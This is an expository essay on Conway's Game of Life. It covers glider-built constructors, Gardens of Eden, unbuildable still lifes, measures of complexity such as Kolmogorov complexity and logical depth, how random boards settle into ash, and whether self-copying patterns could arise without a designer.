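The first design took 329 gliders. Later in 2018 Chris Cain replaced its fixed circuitry with twelve travelling patterns that send out streams of gliders, which cut the number to 59. Other improvements brought it to 32 by July 2020. That September Daniel Vargas proposed a 17-glider design that uses only four of these patterns. A version from November 2022 needs only 15 and also clears away its own debris. LifeWiki's *Reverse caber-tosser* still gives 15 as the record. It mentions that 13 or even 12 might be possible,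 but nobody has produced such a design.

Fifteen gliders have only 75 live cells, but the starting pattern is simple only if one ignores the spacing. In 2024 Vladan Majerech shortened the instructions for one demonstration target to 862,565 binary digits. The starting distance encodes these instructions, so it is a number with about 260,000 decimal digits. No computer can run this pattern directly, so enthusiasts check the designs with a smaller pattern that delivers the same digits by other means. The result proves what is possible but has little use as a building method.

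### Why some patterns have no past

All these machines can build any pattern that gliders can build, but no others. The most basic reason some patterns cannot be built is that different states can lead to the same next generation. For example, a single live cell in the middle of an otherwise empty five-by-five square dies at once without bringing any other cell to life, and it is too far from the cells outside the square to affect them. The next generation is therefore the same as if the square had been empty, whatever surrounds it.

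Some configurations have no predecessor because states merge, meaning that different states can lead to the same next state. Such a configuration is called a Garden of Eden, since it can occur only at the beginning. On an infinite grid, merging alone wouldn't prove that they exist, because a rule on an infinite set can send two members to the same result and still reach every member. The proof therefore counts the possible patterns in a finite square.

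A square 5m cells wide can be divided into m² tiles, each five cells by five. The square's contents determine the next generation of every cell except those in its outermost ring. The remaining inner square is 5m − 2 cells wide and has 2^((5m − 2)²) possible contents. If a tile's only live cell is at its centre, emptying the tile doesn't change the next generation, so any contents of the inner square that can arise can arise from a start with no such tile. Each tile then has 2^25 − 1 possible contents, so there are only (2^25 − 1)^(m²) starts to consider.

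The outer ring adds to the number of possible starts, but it grows only in proportion to m, while the number of tiles, each of which loses one option, grows in proportion to m². Once the square is about 2.3 billion cells wide, there are fewer starts than possible results, so some results have no predecessor. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved the general theorem that a cellular automaton has Gardens of Eden exactly when it has two different finite patterns that always lead to the same result (Beer, 2022, *Cultivating the Garden of Eden*).

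Known Gardens of Eden are far smaller than the counting argument requires. Roger Banks found the first in 1971, a rectangle of 33 by 9 cells with 226 of them live, and Don Woods checked it. Any configuration that contains this rectangle is also a Garden of Eden. Later searches found examples of ten by ten cells. Beer spent several years showing that none fits in a seven-by-seven square, which has about 563 trillion possible arrangements, but did not settle the eight-by-eight or nine-by-nine cases.

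Most configurations of a large grid are Gardens of Eden, although they seem rare to anyone who plays with small patterns. An infinite grid filled at random contains Banks's rectangle somewhere with probability 1, for the same reason that it contains every computer. Almost every configuration of the infinite grid is therefore impossible for Life to produce. *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2019) proves that a program can always determine whether a given configuration with finitely many live cells has a predecessor. No such program exists for some other two-dimensional cellular automata.

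### Patterns with a limited past

In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a configuration that has a predecessor but whose predecessors are all Gardens of Eden. Nobody found one until 2016, when an enthusiast known as mtve produced examples with predecessors going back exactly one, two and three generations. In 2022 Salo and Törmä proved that for every n, some configuration has an nth predecessor but no (n + 1)st.

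Their proof uses a repeating pattern six cells wide and three high, which they named köynnös, the Finnish word for vine. When it fills the grid, it never changes, and its only predecessor is itself. Changing one cell creates a disturbance that spreads left and right by exactly one column per generation and never dies out. Running Life for n generations after this change produces a configuration with n predecessors.

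The disturbance cannot have a history longer than n generations. Salo and Törmä proved that if intact köynnös surrounds a disturbance, the previous generation must also have been köynnös, with a disturbance at least one column narrower on each side. Going back n generations shrinks the disturbance to the width of the single changed cell. One more step back would leave no room for it, so that earlier configuration would have to be undisturbed köynnös. But undisturbed köynnös never changes, so it could not have produced the disturbance.

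### A still life that gliders cannot make

A still life can't be a Garden of Eden, because it is its own predecessor. But Conway suspected that some still lifes were impossible to build. In a 1992 email, reproduced in cp4space's *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled*, he imagined a "Godlike still-life" that could exist only if it had always existed.

In January 2022, Salo and Törmä found a pattern that glider collisions cannot build. They searched repeating patterns with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, and found one they called kynnös. A patch of it measuring 22 by 28 cells, with a few cells missing at the corners, can be on the grid only if it was in the same place one generation earlier. It must therefore have been there in every generation back to the start. If gliders set out from far away, the building site is empty at the start,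 so their collisions can never produce the patch. A single glider can destroy the patch, and nothing can rebuild it.

The patch needs extra cells around it to make a complete still life. The first version had 374 live cells, and Oscar Cunningham soon reduced this to 306, which he proved to be the minimum for that patch. Others then found different patches with the same property. LifeWiki's *Unique father problem* reports a still life of 154 cells, found in April 2025. Gliders can make every still life of up to 23 cells, so the smallest one they can't make has between 24 and 154 cells.

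A closed ring of kynnös also works as a seal, because if it is thick enough and still intact, nothing has ever crossed it. Salo and Törmä used such rings to make patterns with very long but finite histories. Inside the ring, a gun feeds a chain of devices that each pass on one glider in four, and the last device eventually fires a glider into the ring. A square pattern n cells wide built this way can have a past of roughly 2^(n²/368) generations. Its past can't be endless, because the sealed interior has a limited number of states and, given an endless past, would already be repeating itself.

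### Patterns that cannot both appear late

The limit set consists of the configurations with predecessors of every depth, meaning those that can occur after any number of generations from a suitable starting configuration. It includes köynnös, kynnös and every other still life. Salo and Törmä showed that, for every large enough n, there are two patterns, each n cells wide, that both occur in the limit set but never in the same configuration of it at a separation of n/15. They left open whether two patterns from the limit set could be incompatible at every distance.

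In September 2026, Gan, Li and Zhu proved in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* that there are two patterns in Life that can each occur arbitrarily late, but no configuration in the limit set contains both, however far apart they are. One pattern is the other rotated by 90 degrees.

The proof follows the patterns backwards in time. Patches of kynnös help ensure that the first pattern was already in place two generations earlier, four generations earlier, and so on. The pattern also forces its predecessors to contain a vertical strip three columns wide, which must extend by another row at both ends with each generation further back. The turned pattern forces a horizontal strip in the same way. If both patterns were present, the two strips would have to cross far enough back.

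The vertical and horizontal strips can't cross. The rows of the vertical strip repeat in the order 000, 001, 001, 101, where 1 is a live cell, so its middle column is always dead. The horizontal strip is the same arrangement turned through 90 degrees, so its middle row is always dead. The three-by-three square where they cross would therefore need a dead middle row, and the vertical strip's only dead row is 000. The rows on either side of it are 101 and 001, so three corners of the square are live and one is dead. The horizontal strip, being rotated, requires a different corner to be dead, so some cell would have to be both live and dead.

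Gan and colleagues checked two local steps by computer, the persistence of the pattern and the growth of the strip, and proved the rest by hand. The result still allows both patterns on a grid at the start and for a while afterwards, but the distance between them has to grow in proportion to the number of generations that have passed.

Life can carry out any computation despite these limits, because a computation may represent its data in any code that an observer can read. Nothing in Life can build Banks's rectangle, but a universal constructor should be able to place 226 of Goucher's metacells in the same arrangement and let the simulated Life run from there. The pattern of real cells would have a predecessor, although the configuration it represents has none.

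## What "arbitrarily complex" means

Whether Life can produce arbitrarily complex behaviour depends on how one measures complexity. The best-known measure is the length of an object's shortest description. By that measure, a simple pattern in Life stays simple for an extremely long time, even if it is a universal computer. Another measure is the amount of computation needed to produce a state, and by this measure a simple pattern can become arbitrarily complex.

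### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. A row of a million live cells has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because there are far too few short programs to produce every possible record. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counting argument that fewer than about one string in a thousand has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

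A program for the state of Life after t generations needs only three parts. The first is code that applies the rule over and over and counts the generations. The second is the shortest program for the starting pattern, and the third is the shortest program for the number t. Together they output the state, so its shortest program can't be longer than their total length:

K(state at time t) ≤ K(starting pattern) + K(t) + a constant

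The constant is the length of the first part, which is the same for every pattern and every t. Writing t in binary takes about log₂ t bits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concludes in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the K of any deterministic system with a simple start grows at most logarithmically with time, much more slowly than the system's appearance suggests.

At generation 1,000 the R-pentomino is a spread of debris that has still not settled, yet 37 bits and a few lines of fixed code determine every cell on the board. The rule takes 18 bits, because there are 2^18 rules of its type. The starting pattern takes nine, because it fits in a three-by-three box (011, 110, 010). The generation number takes ten, because 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary. Specifying generation 1,000,000 instead would take only ten more bits.

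A rule therefore adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A state with a high K needs either a complicated start or an enormous running time. A typical random square of 100 by 100 cells has a K of 10,000 bits. For a simple pattern to gain that much, it would have to run for about 2^10,000 generations, a number with 3,011 digits.

Given unlimited time, though, K passes every limit for any pattern that never repeats a state. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so the pattern must eventually reach states that need longer ones. Gosper's gun does this as well as any computer does, because describing its state requires stating how many gliders it has released. By this measure Life can be arbitrarily complex, but only in a sense that also applies to a machine that counts upwards.

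The bound applies to the 15-glider construction too. The constructor can turn a description into an object, but it has to be given the description. Similar reasoning comes up in arguments about goals, because a short program that searches for the best outcome is also a short description of that outcome.

K can fall much faster than it can rise, because different states of Life often lead to the same later state. A random pattern that dies out starts with a high K and ends as an empty board.

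### A simple whole with complicated parts

One short program can run all programs, including those that never stop. It works in rounds, because if it tried to finish program 1 before starting program 2, it might never reach program 2. In the first round it runs one step of program 1. In the second it runs another step of program 1 and the first step of program 2. Each later round runs the first step of one new program and the next step of every program already started, so every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

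Computer scientists call this method dovetailing. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) credits Marchal with inventing the "universal dovetailer", which runs every program on every input, but exponentially slowly. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a faster schedule, which produces each result within a constant factor of the time the fastest program for it would take alone.

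Because Life is Turing complete, some finite pattern runs this program. That pattern is simple, yet its history contains every finite computation in coded form, including a run of Life from every finite starting pattern. The history also contains every finite string of bits, however random, because for each string there is a program that prints it.

This doesn't contradict the bound, which is about the whole board. A part of the board can have a much higher K than the whole, because its description also has to say where the part is:

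K(part) ≤ K(whole) + K(location of the part) + a constant

One line of code can print every number from 000 to 999, but picking out 737 from the list takes three digits, as many as writing it down. The same is true of the Life pattern that runs every program. If a random string of 10,000 bits appears somewhere in the pattern's history, specifying when and where it appears takes nearly 10,000 bits. Schmidhuber, in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, applies this idea to physics and suggests that computing all possible universes might take much less information than computing only ours.

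So a simple start can produce parts of any complexity, but the highly complex ones are extremely hard to reach. Take a square of 100 by 100 cells from the R-pentomino's first trillion generations. Specifying the square takes about 40 bits each for its generation and two coordinates, so its K is at most about 120 bits plus a modest constant, far below the 10,000 bits of a typical random square. Any square of this size that a person could ever watch develop from such a small start has at most a tiny fraction of the K of random noise.

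### When time is limited

People who watch the R-pentomino still find it complicated because its short description is useful only to someone who knows the starting pattern and has time to run it. Aaronson therefore suggests counting only programs that finish quickly. The short program for a late state takes too long to qualify, so the shortest program that does qualify can be much longer.

Finzi and colleagues tested a related idea on three rules for a row of cells, in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Every such rule takes eight bits to write down. They trained language models to predict what random rows of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which gives simple repeating behaviour, the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the output was noise to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving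 slowly with more computing power.

The researchers divide what such a predictor faces into the unpredictability that remains after training and "epiplexity", their term for the length of the best predictive program that runs within the time limit. Rule 30 produced a lot of unpredictability and almost no epiplexity, while rule 54 produced both. The researchers expect something similar in Life, where a predictor without the time to run the rule would have to learn about blocks, gliders and their collisions. That takes a much longer program than the rule itself. They have not proved this for Life, but their results show that three rules with equally short descriptions can leave a limited observer with very different amounts to learn.

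### Logical depth

K also doesn't match what most people mean by complexity, because it is highest for random noise. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure in 1988. According to the abstract reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), he wanted to separate things that seem trivial, such as a perfect crystal or a gas, from things that contain evidence of an eventful history, such as a human body.

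Bennett's measure, logical depth, is roughly how long the shortest program for an object takes to run. A slightly longer program might be much faster, so the full definition allows programs other than the shortest. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, defines the depth of x at significance s as the shortest running time of any program for x that can itself be compressed by less than s bits. Any faster program for x can therefore be compressed by at least s bits.

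An empty board is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. Random noise is shallow too, because its shortest program is little more than a copy of the noise and an instruction to print it. The second million digits of pi may be deep. They look random, but a short program can produce them by computing pi and discarding the first million digits. Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that nobody has proved that no equally short program is faster.

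Depth can grow under a simple rule because simulating more generations barely lengthens the program but greatly increases its running time. Each extra binary digit in t roughly doubles the number of generations to simulate. If no program of similar length computes the state faster, the state's depth grows with the simulation's running time. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives the example of the central column in the history of a one-dimensional automaton. The column's K is close to zero, but computing its first N cells by running the rule takes a number of operations proportional to N², so its depth is presumably large.

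The absence of a shortcut is essential, and whether Life lacks shortcuts in general is the question of computational irreducibility. Gosper's gun has a shortcut, because its state after a billion generations is the gun and an evenly spaced line of gliders, which a program can write out directly. The R-pentomino has one too after generation 1,103, because from then on a program only has to move six gliders and turn four blinkers. Before that, the obvious alternative to simulation is to list the objects. At generation 1,103, listing the 25 objects at roughly 20 bits each for type and position would take about 500 bits, compared with 38 bits and some fixed code for the history. But Bennett said that depth becomes reliable only for objects of more than a few thousand bits, because below that the choice of computer matters too much, so the R-pentomino is a good illustration of depth but too small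 to be a rigorous example.

Bennett did prove that depth has no upper limit. He described a short program that does the following for any sufficiently large number N:

1. It simulates every possible program for up to 2^N steps. For each string of N bits, it works out the chance that a program chosen by coin tosses would print that string within the time limit.
2. It prints the first string whose chance is less than 2^(−N/2).

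Such a string must exist because the chances add up to no more than 1, so at most 2^(N/2) of the 2^N strings can reach that level. Coin tossing produces any given program of L bits with a chance of 2^(−L), so any program that prints the chosen string within 2^N steps must be more than N/2 bits long. Bennett's program is far shorter, because it needs only fixed code and the number N. The string therefore has a very short description, but every description nearly as short takes more than 2^N steps to run.

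Bennett called running this program "utterly nonphysical", since it needs an exponential amount of memory and even more time. Life's grid is infinite, so the universality theorem still covers it. A finite pattern could run the program for successive values of N, leaving deeper and deeper strings on the board. The board as a whole would also be deep, because reading a string off it is quick and, under Bennett's slow growth law, a quick process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one.

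This is the best support for the claim that simple rules can produce arbitrarily complex results, because it doesn't depend on a complicated start or on picking out a rare part. But it requires accepting computing time as a measure of complexity. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette were reluctant to do so in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), pointing to Life as evidence that a short, fast program can behave in very complicated ways. A pattern that most people would call intricate may take very little time to compute, so its depth is small. For example, a modern computer can run the R-pentomino for a thousand generations in a fraction of a second.

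Depth also separates what a system could do from what it has done. Bennett rejected universality as a measure of complexity because it belongs to the rule and is the same whether the board is empty or full of machinery. In a blog post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he called an object "ambitious" if it makes a computer start a long calculation but contains no evidence that the calculation has taken place. A computer in Life is ambitious in generation 0 and becomes deep only by running.

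### A statistical measure

Neither K nor depth can be computed in general, so researchers use statistics to measure actual boards. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (Astore, Frery and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of 10,000 generations on boards of 1,024 by 1,024 cells whose opposite edges were joined. The boards were filled at random, with 10, 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the cells live.

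To score a generation, the method followed a winding path that visits every cell and mostly keeps neighbours close together. It cut the path into blocks of 8, 16 or 32 cells and read each block as a binary number. It then took every run of five or six consecutive numbers and recorded only how they ranked by size, which for six numbers gives 720 possible orders.

The first score, the entropy H, is 1 if all the orders are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. The second, the statistical complexity C, multiplies H by a measure of how far the orders are from being equally common. Pure noise has an H of 1 and a C of 0, because all orders are equally common. An empty board scores 0 on both, and C can be high only between these two extremes.

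All the boards moved towards a steady pair of scores, and the distance left to go halved roughly every 900 to 1,200 generations. These are the final scores for runs of six numbers:

| Live cells at the start | H, blocks of 8 | C, blocks of 8 | H, blocks of 32 | C, blocks of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.272 | 0.225 | 0.560 | 0.348 |
| 30% | 0.280 | 0.230 | 0.579 | 0.351 |
| 50% | 0.281 | 0.231 | 0.577 | 0.351 |
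| 80% | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.205 | 0.173 |

The first three starts end up almost the same. The fourth differs because overcrowding kills nearly every cell at once. If a random 80 per cent of cells are live, only about 1 per cent are live in the next generation.

K falls on these boards while C rises. A half-full random board starts with a K of about a million bits, one for each cell, and loses most of it as the board empties and settles. C starts near zero. The rise in C fits the intuition that scattered blocks and blinkers are more organised than noise, but the scores need caution. Changing the block size from 8 to 32 raises C by about half on the same board. A sparse board also has many empty blocks, which makes some orders much more common than others even if the live cells are scattered at random. Comparing each board with a shuffled copy of itself would show how much of C comes from Life's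 objects.

### Four boards compared

Astore and colleagues did not score the R-pentomino or a computer, so the last two entries in the final column follow from the definitions of H and C.

| Board | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | H and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Very low | Very low | Both 0 |
| Random noise | About one bit per cell | Low | H near 1, C near 0 |
| R-pentomino at generation 1,000 | At most 37 bits plus fixed code | At most the time needed to simulate 1,000 generations | Both near 0 on a large board, because nearly every block is empty |
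| Running computer with a short program | Low, growing at most like log t | Can grow without limit if the computation has no shortcut | Depend on the layout of the circuits and the space around them |

Of these measures, only depth can distinguish a computer doing a long calculation from one repeating a trivial loop. Both machines might have programs of the same length, and both would have similar guns and glider streams, so their K and statistical scores could be almost identical.

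## What happens from a random start

Every computer and constructor described so far starts from a pattern that somebody arranged cell by cell. If a coin toss sets each cell instead, most of the live cells die, the survivors gather into small clusters, and after some thousands of generations only scattered still lifes and oscillators remain, known as ash. Nobody has yet seen a random board produce anything like a computer.

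### How a random board settles

In the early 1970s Robert Wainwright placed 4,800 live cells at random on a 120-by-120 board and followed the pattern for 450 generations. He counted 42 short-lived gliders. According to Gardner, no one knew whether the population would eventually vanish or level off.

The share of live cells on a randomly filled board eventually levels off. Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, ran tens of thousands of boards of up to 512 by 512 cells, with opposite edges joined and 30 per cent of the cells live at the start. In the end, 2.87 per cent were live. Earlier simulations had found the same final density for any starting density between roughly 15 and 75 per cent.

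Up to about generation 1,000, the excess over the final density shrinks roughly as one over the square root of time, so it halves each time the number of generations quadruples. The decline then gradually becomes exponential, and the excess halves about every 1,250 generations, close to the rate that Astore and colleagues found for their statistical scores.

A board settles only when its last active patch does. Cornu and Hilhorst's formula puts the most common settling time for a board 512 cells wide at around generation 5,800, and nearly all the boards that size they simulated had settled by generation 20,000. Doubling the width quadruples the number of patches but adds only about 2,500 generations, because late activity dies out by a constant factor in each period, much like radioactive decay. Extrapolated far beyond the sizes they tested, the formula gives a settling time of about 230,000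 generations for a board 10^30 cells wide. However, a board that large would also contain rare patterns that have never appeared in a simulation, which the formula doesn't account for.

The largest census of ash is Catagolue, which Adam Goucher started in 2015 and volunteers run on their computers. Each run begins with a random 16-by-16 square, with about half its cells live, on an otherwise empty, infinite grid. By 2 June 2026, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet*, volunteers had run more than 587 trillion squares and counted about 7.3 quadrillion objects of 553,848 types.

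Nearly all of these types are extremely rare. Blocks, blinkers and beehives dominate, and Cornu and Hilhorst report that the vast majority of objects belong to a dozen or so types, each two to five cells across. LifeWiki's *List of common oscillators* shows that three types account for almost every oscillator in the census, and gliders make up 99.8 per cent of the spaceships in its *List of natural spaceships*. So few objects have more than 50 live cells that Catagolue (2025) can list them all individually.

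The route to this dull result is often complicated. In 2016 Simon Ekström searched random squares of 8 by 8 cells for the sequences of events that recur most often. The R-pentomino's sequence ranks second in LifeWiki's *List of common evolutionary sequences*, so the pattern that Conway couldn't follow to its end in 1970 is common on random boards.

In 1989 Per Bak, Kan Chen and Michael Creutz argued that Life evolves on its own to a critical point, a state in which adding one cell to the ash can set off an avalanche of changes of any size. Larger simulations contradicted this. Cornu and Hilhorst found that Life comes close to such a point but doesn't reach it. Correlations between cells fade over about 50 cells, however long the board runs, so a bigger board mostly produces more of the same ash.

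### How much chance can supply

A bigger board does offer more chances for an unusual pattern to be there from the start. Suppose each cell is live with probability one half, and take one particular pattern that fixes the state of n cells, dead ones included. It could sit in about A places on a board of A cells, ignoring the edges, and each place matches it with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of copies is A/2^n, which is greater than one if

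n < log₂(A)

For a board of 10^60 cells, log₂(A) is about 199. A 14 by 14 square has 196 cells, so any given arrangement of those cells should appear about ten times. A 15 by 15 square has 225 cells, and a given arrangement of them will probably not appear at all, since the expected number of copies is about one 50-millionth. Doubling the area of the board increases the size of the pattern we can expect to find by only one cell.

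Working machinery in Life is much larger than that. Even an OTCA metapixel, which simulates just one cell, measures 2,048 by 2,048 cells, according to saharan, who built a zoomable animation of Life running inside Life.

| Pattern | Cells in its box | Half-full random board needed to expect one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Any given 14-by-14 square | 196 | 10^59 cells |
| Gosper's glider gun | 324 | 3 × 10^97 cells |
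| Rendell's first Turing machine | 2.7 million | About 10^819,000 cells |
| OTCA metapixel | 4.2 million | About 10^1,260,000 cells |
| Rendell's universal machine | 10 billion | About 10^3,000,000,000 cells |

The table somewhat overstates the difficulty because its figures are for exact copies. Many variants of a machine would work equally well, and some cells in its box may not matter. But even if half the cells in the box of Rendell's first machine could be in either state, the board would still need about 10^409,000 cells.

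A more serious reservation is that a large pattern can grow from a small one. Gardner mentions a pattern of 21 live cells that turns into Gosper's gun, so the gun can appear on much smaller boards than the table suggests. Nobody knows whether any 14-by-14 square grows into a computer. Such a square would need empty space around it while it grew, which a half-full board doesn't provide.

### Why machines break

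Even a machine that is complete from the start is vulnerable on a random board. Disturbances can travel at up to one cell per generation. Rendell's first Turing machine is 1,600 cells across its shorter side, so a disturbance from outside could reach its middle within 800 generations, well before the machine finishes a single step, which takes 11,040 generations.

An empty margin would protect the machine for a while. Conway showed that nothing can advance along a row or column into empty space at more than half the speed of light. The machine takes 165,600 generations to double a string of two 1s, so about 83,000 empty cells on every side would keep it safe until it finished. The machine and margin together would cover 28 billion cells, roughly ten thousand times the area of the machine alone. On a half-full random board, each of those cells would have to start in the right state by chance.

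A single extra live cell can destroy a stable pattern. Gardner describes an infinite field of regularly spaced blocks to which Wainwright added one live cell. In one position, touching the corners of four blocks, the cell vanished and the field returned to its original state two generations later. In another, it started a zone of destruction that spread at the speed of light (one cell per generation), probably forever. Guttesen (2026), in *Game of Life on Archimedean Lattices*, applied the same rule to other tilings and found long strings of live cells that stay unchanged if left alone but usually collapse when a glider hits them.

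When researchers add single cells to ash, the resulting activity dies away, and long disturbances become rarer on a time scale of about 1,900 generations. The ash changes but remains ash, whereas a machine disturbed in the same way usually turns into ash. Nobody has proved that every machine in Life must be this fragile. Whether one could be protected by having it clear its surroundings is a separate engineering problem.

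### Conway's expectation

*Winning Ways*, which Conway co-wrote, calls it probable that "intelligent self-reproducing animals" would eventually inhabit parts of a large enough random board. In Gardner's account of the reasoning, self-copying patterns would arise by chance. The best adapted would last longer, and encounters with their surroundings would cause mutations, most harmful and a few useful. Gardner preferred the word "possible" to "probable".

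William Poundstone developed the idea in *The Recursive Universe* (1985), where the random board is vast and starts almost empty. If one cell in a billion is live, a pattern with k live cells appears about once in every 10^(9k) cells, provided the space it needs is empty, as it usually is on such a board. Rendell's first machine has 36,500 live cells, so a board of about 10^328,500 cells should contain one. A half-full board would have to be far larger, because the machine is mostly empty space. Including the safety margin hardly changes the figure, and most stray live cells there would be isolated and die at once.

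Self-copying patterns are proved to appear on a random board, at least if it is infinite. Every finite pattern appears somewhere on such a board with probability 1, and Greene's 2013 replicator is a finite pattern that copies itself. According to cp4space, Goucher's metacell can also multiply without limit on an otherwise empty grid if suitably programmed.

There is a partial argument that a replicator would survive. If one cell in a billion starts alive, patterns of five live cells, the fewest that a glider can start from, would occur about once in 10^45 cells. A replicator would probably make a great many copies before the first glider hit it. In the long run, though, its descendants would share the board with other patterns that spread. The smallest patterns that grow forever have ten live cells, so they would outnumber anything like Greene's replicator, which has 290,096, by a factor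 of more than 10^2,000,000. Sparse boards do develop large and elaborate structures when such patterns collide, but nobody has seen one copy itself.

Heredity is the weakest part of the case for evolution in Life. Von Neumann's method copies the description without acting on it, so in principle offspring would inherit a mutation in any part that the copying doesn't depend on. Nobody has shown that accidents in Life produce such mutations often enough for selection to act on them, and a collision is much more likely to stop the machine than to change a single instruction harmlessly.

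Intelligence is a further step, supported only by analogy with life on Earth. A finite board must also eventually repeat itself, which limits the time available. Gardner's "possible" fits what has been established better than Conway's "probable". For "probable" to be right, self-copying patterns in Life would have to survive damage and vary, and the known ones were not designed to do either.

### Self-copying that nobody designed

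Outside Life, self-copying has arisen quickly from random starts. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs were in an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, including one that copied a byte from one place to another.

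In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes and ran it. It then cut the string in half and put both halves back. The string served as both program and data, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. Random mutation also changed about one byte in 4,000 per round. Nothing scored the programs or rewarded copying.

Little seemed to happen at first. Then, in about 40 per cent of runs, a program that copied itself over its partners appeared within 16,000 rounds, and its copies soon took over the population. Self-copying programs arose even when the researchers turned off background mutation, so the programs' rewriting of one another was enough to produce them.

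The estimate for random boards also applies here. The starting population had 2^23 bytes, and each byte takes eight bits to specify, so a given run of adjacent bytes was likely to appear by chance only if it was no longer than two or three bytes. A working copier needs more instructions than that, although they need not be adjacent and many different arrangements will work. The interactions evidently assembled much of it.

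The same study's result for SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, matters more for Life. The researchers could write a self-copying program in SUBLEQ by hand, but none ever arose from a random start. SUBLEQ is also Turing complete, so a system can allow both computation and self-copying and still, as far as anyone has observed, not produce copiers from a random start. The researchers suspected that the length of the shortest copier was important, and it is longer in SUBLEQ than in the languages where copiers arose.

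Life looks unpromising by that standard, because it has no instruction that copies anything, and Greene's replicator takes 237 million generations to do what a short loop does in Brainfuck. The programs were also more sheltered than patterns in Life, because a byte stays the same until a mutation or an instruction changes it, and only one partner can interfere at a time. *Computational Life* makes it more credible that self-copying can start without a designer, but it tells us little about how long that would take in Life.

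Researchers can also make self-copying easier by putting much of the design into the rule instead of the starting pattern. In 1997 Hui-Hsien Chou and James Reggia got self-copying loops to form from randomly scattered parts by designing a rule for the purpose, with many more states than Life's. In *Continuous Game of Life*, Guillet and Jülicher (2026) replaced the grid with a smooth surface and the counts of neighbours with weighted averages over a small and a large surrounding area. A blob on this surface develops a nucleus and a shell and then divides, somewhat as a living cell does. But Guillet and Jülicher tuned the rule's six main parameters until the blobs behaved this way, and stretched the first blob slightly to help it divide.

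### Designers and evolution

All this strengthens a common objection that Life's computers show their builders' ingenuity and reveal little about what simple rules do by themselves. Stephen Wolfram draws the same distinction in *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*, where he treats these machines as engineering, separate from the question of what Life "naturally does". The census supports this distinction. Very few of its quadrillions of objects have even 50 live cells, while Rendell's first machine has 36,500, and a person chose where to put them.

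The objection is right that the machines prove only that the rule permits computation, and that no number of them would show that computation is a normal outcome. It applies less well to the machines' parts, many of which people found rather than invented. Gliders often appear in random debris, and the queen bee, the central component of Gosper's gun, appears as the R-pentomino evolves.

Defenders of Life's relevance reply that intricate structures don't need a designer. Living things on Earth are at least as intricate as Rendell's machine, and they evolved without a plan. If selection can work on patterns in Life, then it could eventually produce the kind of machine that human engineers built more quickly.

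Experiments support part of this reply. Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, evolved starting patterns, judging their fitness by their success in one-against-one contests in the Immigration Game, a two-player version of Life. Guttesen used a similar search to find a glider gun for Life's rule on a tiling of hexagons and triangles. The program made small random changes to a static wall and fired a glider at it. It then scored how completely the wall recovered and how closely the outgoing pattern matched the one wanted, and deducted points for debris. After about 100,000 sets of changes, it had a wall that reliably turned gliders back.

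In both cases, however, a person provided the selection. Turney set up the tournament. Guttesen picked the first wall by hand, wrote the scoring formula and worked out how to combine four pairs of walls into a gun that fires every 276 generations. These searches show that blind variation can find useful machinery in such worlds if something outside the grid keeps the better versions. On a random board, nothing keeps them until a pattern can copy itself with inheritable changes, and in Life that has so far been achieved only in theory.

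## Whether gliders and computers in Life are emergent

The rule of Life concerns single cells and their neighbours, and no cell moves. Yet people usually describe a board in terms of gliders that travel, guns that fire and eaters that destroy whatever hits them. Philosophers and scientists often call such things emergent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that, in the general notion, an emergent thing depends on its parts but is also in some way autonomous from them. A glider depends on its cells, but it is harder to say how it could also be autonomous from them, because the rule already determines the state of every cell in every generation.

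### Whether a glider really moves

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in *Real Patterns* (1991) whether gliders really move or only seem to. Flashing dots on a screen are the standard example of apparent motion. The glider at generation 4 also shares only one live cell with the glider at generation 0, so calling them the same object is a choice about how to describe the grid.

Dennett's answer begins with the claim that a pattern of any kind is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map, a list of the state of every dot, even if nobody has found that description. He illustrated this with pictures of 900 dots printed as black and white bars, with varying numbers of random misprints. With few misprints, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer than 900 bits. As the misprints increase, the list grows until describing the bars no longer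 saves any bits.

A glider passes this test easily. A bit map of a 1,000-by-1,000 board takes a million bits, but if the board contains only a glider, about 24 bits are enough: 20 for its position and four for its direction and phase. The description also keeps working over time, because an observer can find the glider 400 generations later by moving it 100 cells along its diagonal instead of applying the rule to the whole board 400 times.

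Brevity alone would be too weak a test, because every state of the R-pentomino also has a short description, but anyone who wants to use that description has to run the pattern. The glider description is better because it also saves work, and Dennett's main example depends on that saving.

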